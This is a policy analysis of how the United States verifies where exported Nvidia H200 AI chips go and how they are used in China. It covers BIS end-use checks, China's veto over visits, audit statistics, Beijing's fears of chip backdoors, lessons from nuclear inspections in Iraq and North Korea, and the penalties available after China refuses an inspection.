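An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. The rule does not require the laboratory to test how well the chips resist tampering, or anyone to repeat the test in China.

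The rule gives inspectors no right to enter a Chinese data center. BIS says it will routinely confirm the exporter's certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", which could include a visit but does not oblige the buyer to allow one. Individual licenses can carry further terms, which Commerce does not normally publish. Nvidia described its approvals as subject to strict conditions and limited volumes. Commerce defended its licensing by pointing to the "additional national security-related requirements" in the January rule (Goel, in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*), but those requirements are mostly written promises once the chips have arrived.

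### How American officials get into Chinese sites

American end-use checks in China are older than AI chips. The Commerce Department announced its hundredth check there in about 2000, and most had been on high-performance computers. Cooperation was uneven, and in April 2004 the department signed an agreement with China's Ministry of Commerce on how visits would work. FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks* describes years of American complaints before the agreement.

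Under the present arrangement, Beijing can veto American checks on exported goods. In most countries American officers have broad discretion to check goods for up to five years after shipment. In China they need government approval and must visit within 180 days, according to *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win-at-All-Costs Approach* (2024), a law firm's summary of a congressional report. If an AI chip lasts three years, that period covers the first 16 percent of its life, and an owner could wait until it ends before opening any servers.

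For some licenses, the buyer must also obtain a statement about the end user from China's Ministry of Commerce before the sale, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. An exporter worried about the Chinese state therefore starts with a document from that state, and must ask the same state for permission to visit and check that document.

China used its veto to block every check for more than two years before October 2022, according to Kevin Kurland, an American official. Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* describes the policy BIS then adopted for companies whose government prevents a check. If 60 days pass without a visit, BIS automatically considers adding the company to the Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork and suspicion. After another 60 days, it considers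 the Entity List, which can cut the company off from American technology.

BIS completed more than 130 end-use checks in China in the year after it changed its Unverified List policy, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Russian companies on the Unverified List faced the same threat of being moved to the Entity List, and BIS moved all of them. Russia was already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine, so its government had much less trade left to protect.

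The end of China's pandemic travel restrictions in the winter of 2022–23 would also have made visits easier, so the policy may not fully explain the change. But the change began when most of the restrictions were still in force or only just ending. In November 2022, Pan reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies were contacting American officials to ask for checks. By early December, Kessler's predecessor, Alan Estevez, had noticed a "change in attitude" at the Ministry of Commerce (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022)).

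The increase also appears in the U.S. Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which counted the post-shipment checks that BIS selected in mainland China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Checks selected |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

The numbers for 2021 and 2022 are above zero probably because they include Hong Kong and visits that officers never made. The five-year total was 642 checks for 9.3 million exports, or about one check for every 14,600. This ratio understates the effort, since most of those exports were ordinary goods that nobody would think of inspecting.

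The audit also found failures within BIS itself. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in the agency's system, some for years. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and BIS managers did not know until the auditors told them. In 13 cases with a bad result, staff had not put the Chinese party on the agency's watch list. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. An exporting state that loses track of its own checks cannot easily tell whether the other government is stalling or was never asked to allow a visit.

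An officer rates a check "unverified" if the end user would not cooperate, access was restricted, or the officer could not find the goods. The rating covers both innocently lost invoices and deliberate refusals, so it would need to be split before anyone could use it to measure how China treats inspectors.

### The importer's case

The Chinese government has its own reasons to distrust these chips. If they report their location to an American server, American officials will learn where China's largest data centers are, which would matter in a war. An off-switch would let a foreign government shut down computers that a bank or hospital relies on during a trade dispute. If someone stole the issuer's signing key, a third country might be able to do the same.

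In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Nobody has published evidence of either in the H20, but the regulator's concern about future chips was reasonable because the Chip Security Act was already before Congress.

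American precautions have added to the suspicion. The White House said that H200s would undergo a "security review" in the United States before going to China, and the government collects its 25 percent fee as a tariff when the chips arrive from factories in Taiwan (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Chinese officials reportedly worry that someone could plant hidden vulnerabilities in the chips while they are in the United States (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*).

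China responded by limiting where the chips could go. In January 2026 officials were preparing to bar H200s from the military, sensitive agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies, according to Business Day's *Nvidia demands full upfront payment for H200 chip sales to China* (2026). James reports that data centers with state funding may not use foreign AI chips. American license conditions also forbid military use, so both governments want to keep the chips out of the Chinese military, though for opposite reasons. Washington still has no way to confirm that the Chinese military is obeying.

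Beijing has motives besides security. Officials considered making customers buy a certain number of Chinese chips with each H200 order, and the state planning agency must approve every purchase. Beijing also wants most of the licensed chips kept in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland. One company's full allowance of up to 100,000 chips would need about 125 megawatts, more than a fifth of the city's total data-center capacity (Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Regulators eased the block in August to help Chinese developers train advanced models (Goel, in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*). If Beijing had believed the chips were full of backdoors, it probably would not have eased the block for that reason, though it might have accepted some risk on commercial machines that it would not accept in a ministry.

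The sovereignty argument has the same force whether or not Beijing makes it sincerely. The US government paid small American telephone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei because it feared that China could use the equipment to spy on or disrupt their networks. It would be very unlikely to accept Chinese inspectors in an American data center or a Chinese off-switch in the servers.

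Spies have also used inspections as cover. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the inspection agency's knowledge.

Sharing control of an off-switch is only a partial solution. Suppose Washington and Beijing each held a key that signs operating licenses. If a license needed both signatures, Washington could still stop the chips by withholding its own. If either signature were enough, Beijing could license itself. A third country could hold a deciding key, but both governments would have to trust it. Mechanisms that only report on the chips are easier for an importer to accept but do less for the exporter.

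### Iraq and North Korea

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with both an owner that hid and an owner that refused.

Iraq had agreed to let the IAEA verify all its nuclear material. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad about twice a year and found the declared uranium in place as late as November 1990. Meanwhile, Iraq was building uranium enrichment machines in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites, which routine inspections did not cover. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash program to make a bomb from the declared fuel, hoping to finish before inspectors could react.

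Iraq's secret nuclear program came to light only after the country lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired shots over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. Iraq admitted to the program within weeks. The IAEA later drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors ask about and visit more than the declared sites. States have to agree to it separately.

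North Korea openly refused inspections. In 1992, IAEA samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to see two undeclared sites the next year, North Korea turned it down and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1994 deal froze the program under IAEA monitoring, but in December 2002 North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

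North Korea's refusal of inspections was obvious immediately, and a Chinese refusal to admit chip inspectors would be too. The IAEA could not say what happened to North Korea's plutonium afterwards, and although other governments knew they had to assume the worst, this did not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

An adversarial state could also follow Iraq's method closely, leaving its licensed chips untouched for inspectors and doing the forbidden work on smuggled ones. Inspectors who counted every licensed H200 in a ByteDance data center would learn nothing about chips elsewhere.

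Chips are harder to control than nuclear material in other ways. A server with eight chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so eight or nine 20-tonne trucks could carry the hypothetical cluster's 10,000 chips. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find on swabs years later, while a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other chip. Iraq and North Korea had signed treaties that gave an international agency some right to enter. No treaty gives anyone that right over AI chips, and an end-use check is a visit by officials of a rival government.

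A state would also benefit from a breach sooner with AI chips than with nuclear material. North Korea needed almost four years after expelling inspectors to test a weapon, which gave other governments time to negotiate. An unlocked AI chip does useful work the same day. But most of today's chips would be worn out or obsolete within those four years, while plutonium would still be usable.

### What the exporter can do after a refusal

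BIS can stop future sales, but the chips already delivered keep working. Suppose BIS asks to visit the hypothetical cluster 90 days after delivery and the importing government does not answer. The table shows how much of the cluster's 30,000 chip-years of computing remains available to the owner when each penalty can first take effect.

| Event | Days after delivery | Chip-years still to come |
|---|---|---|
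| BIS asks for a visit | 90 | 27,500 |
| Unverified List | 150 | 25,900 |
| Entity List | 210 | 24,200 |
| Entity List after a two-year investigation | 730 | 10,000 |

Even on the fastest timetable, the owner keeps about four-fifths of the computing. Megaspeed was blacklisted roughly two years after Commerce opened its investigation, which is closer to the timetable in the last row.

Withholding spare parts would do little to stop a hostile owner from using the chips. If 5 percent of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 86 percent would still be running after three years. The owner could also do without new software for a while.

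A license lock would make the biggest difference if the owner could not bypass it, but no exported chip has one. If each chip needed a new permission file every 90 days and BIS stopped issuing them on the day of the refusal, the owner would get at most about 2,500 more chip-years.

Exporters can also limit the number of chips at risk by shipping in lots. A buyer with permission for 100,000 chips could receive 10,000 at a time, with a satisfactory visit required before each new lot. If it refused a visit after the first lot, it would have only 10,000 chips. ByteDance and Tencent are roughly in that position now, though only because Beijing rationed the imports and Nvidia then stopped shipping.

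These penalties deter only a government that expects Washington to apply them. In July 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks complained that Commerce had not added any Chinese company to an export blacklist since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. The threat that opened Chinese sites in 2022 may therefore be weaker today. It will weaken further if Chinese chips become good enough that buyers no longer need American ones.

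### Access terms and a record of behavior

Washington could ask for better terms while Chinese companies still want H200s. The most useful change would be to allow visits throughout a chip's life instead of only in the first 180 days. The agreement should also allow the short-notice visits and random laboratory sampling needed to find altered chips. It would need to specify how long a government can delay before the delay counts as a refusal, and which shipments would then stop.

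China would want something in return for accepting inspectors and chips that report on their use. The inspectors could come from a neutral country, which would make them less likely to be spies, and the two sides could publish a list of everything a chip is allowed to report. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised American expectations for end-use checks in Beijing in August 2023, the talks produced a working group on enforcement but no concrete resolutions (Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023)). Negotiators would now be asking for much more than Raimondo did.

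Neither government has published the result of a check at a Chinese site with licensed H200s. Under the existing terms, BIS could request visits to the ByteDance and Tencent sites and publish how long each took to arrange and whether its officers could choose which racks to see.

If China granted all of 30 randomly chosen inspection requests, its refusal rate would be below about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But a state with one site to hide could refuse inspectors only there. BIS would learn more by asking to see places that already look suspicious, such as a building that draws too little power for the servers it supposedly holds. If a government promptly opened several of these sites, an exporter could put some trust in custody there, but if it kept them shut, the exporter should treat chips under that government as if they were already in a state laboratory.
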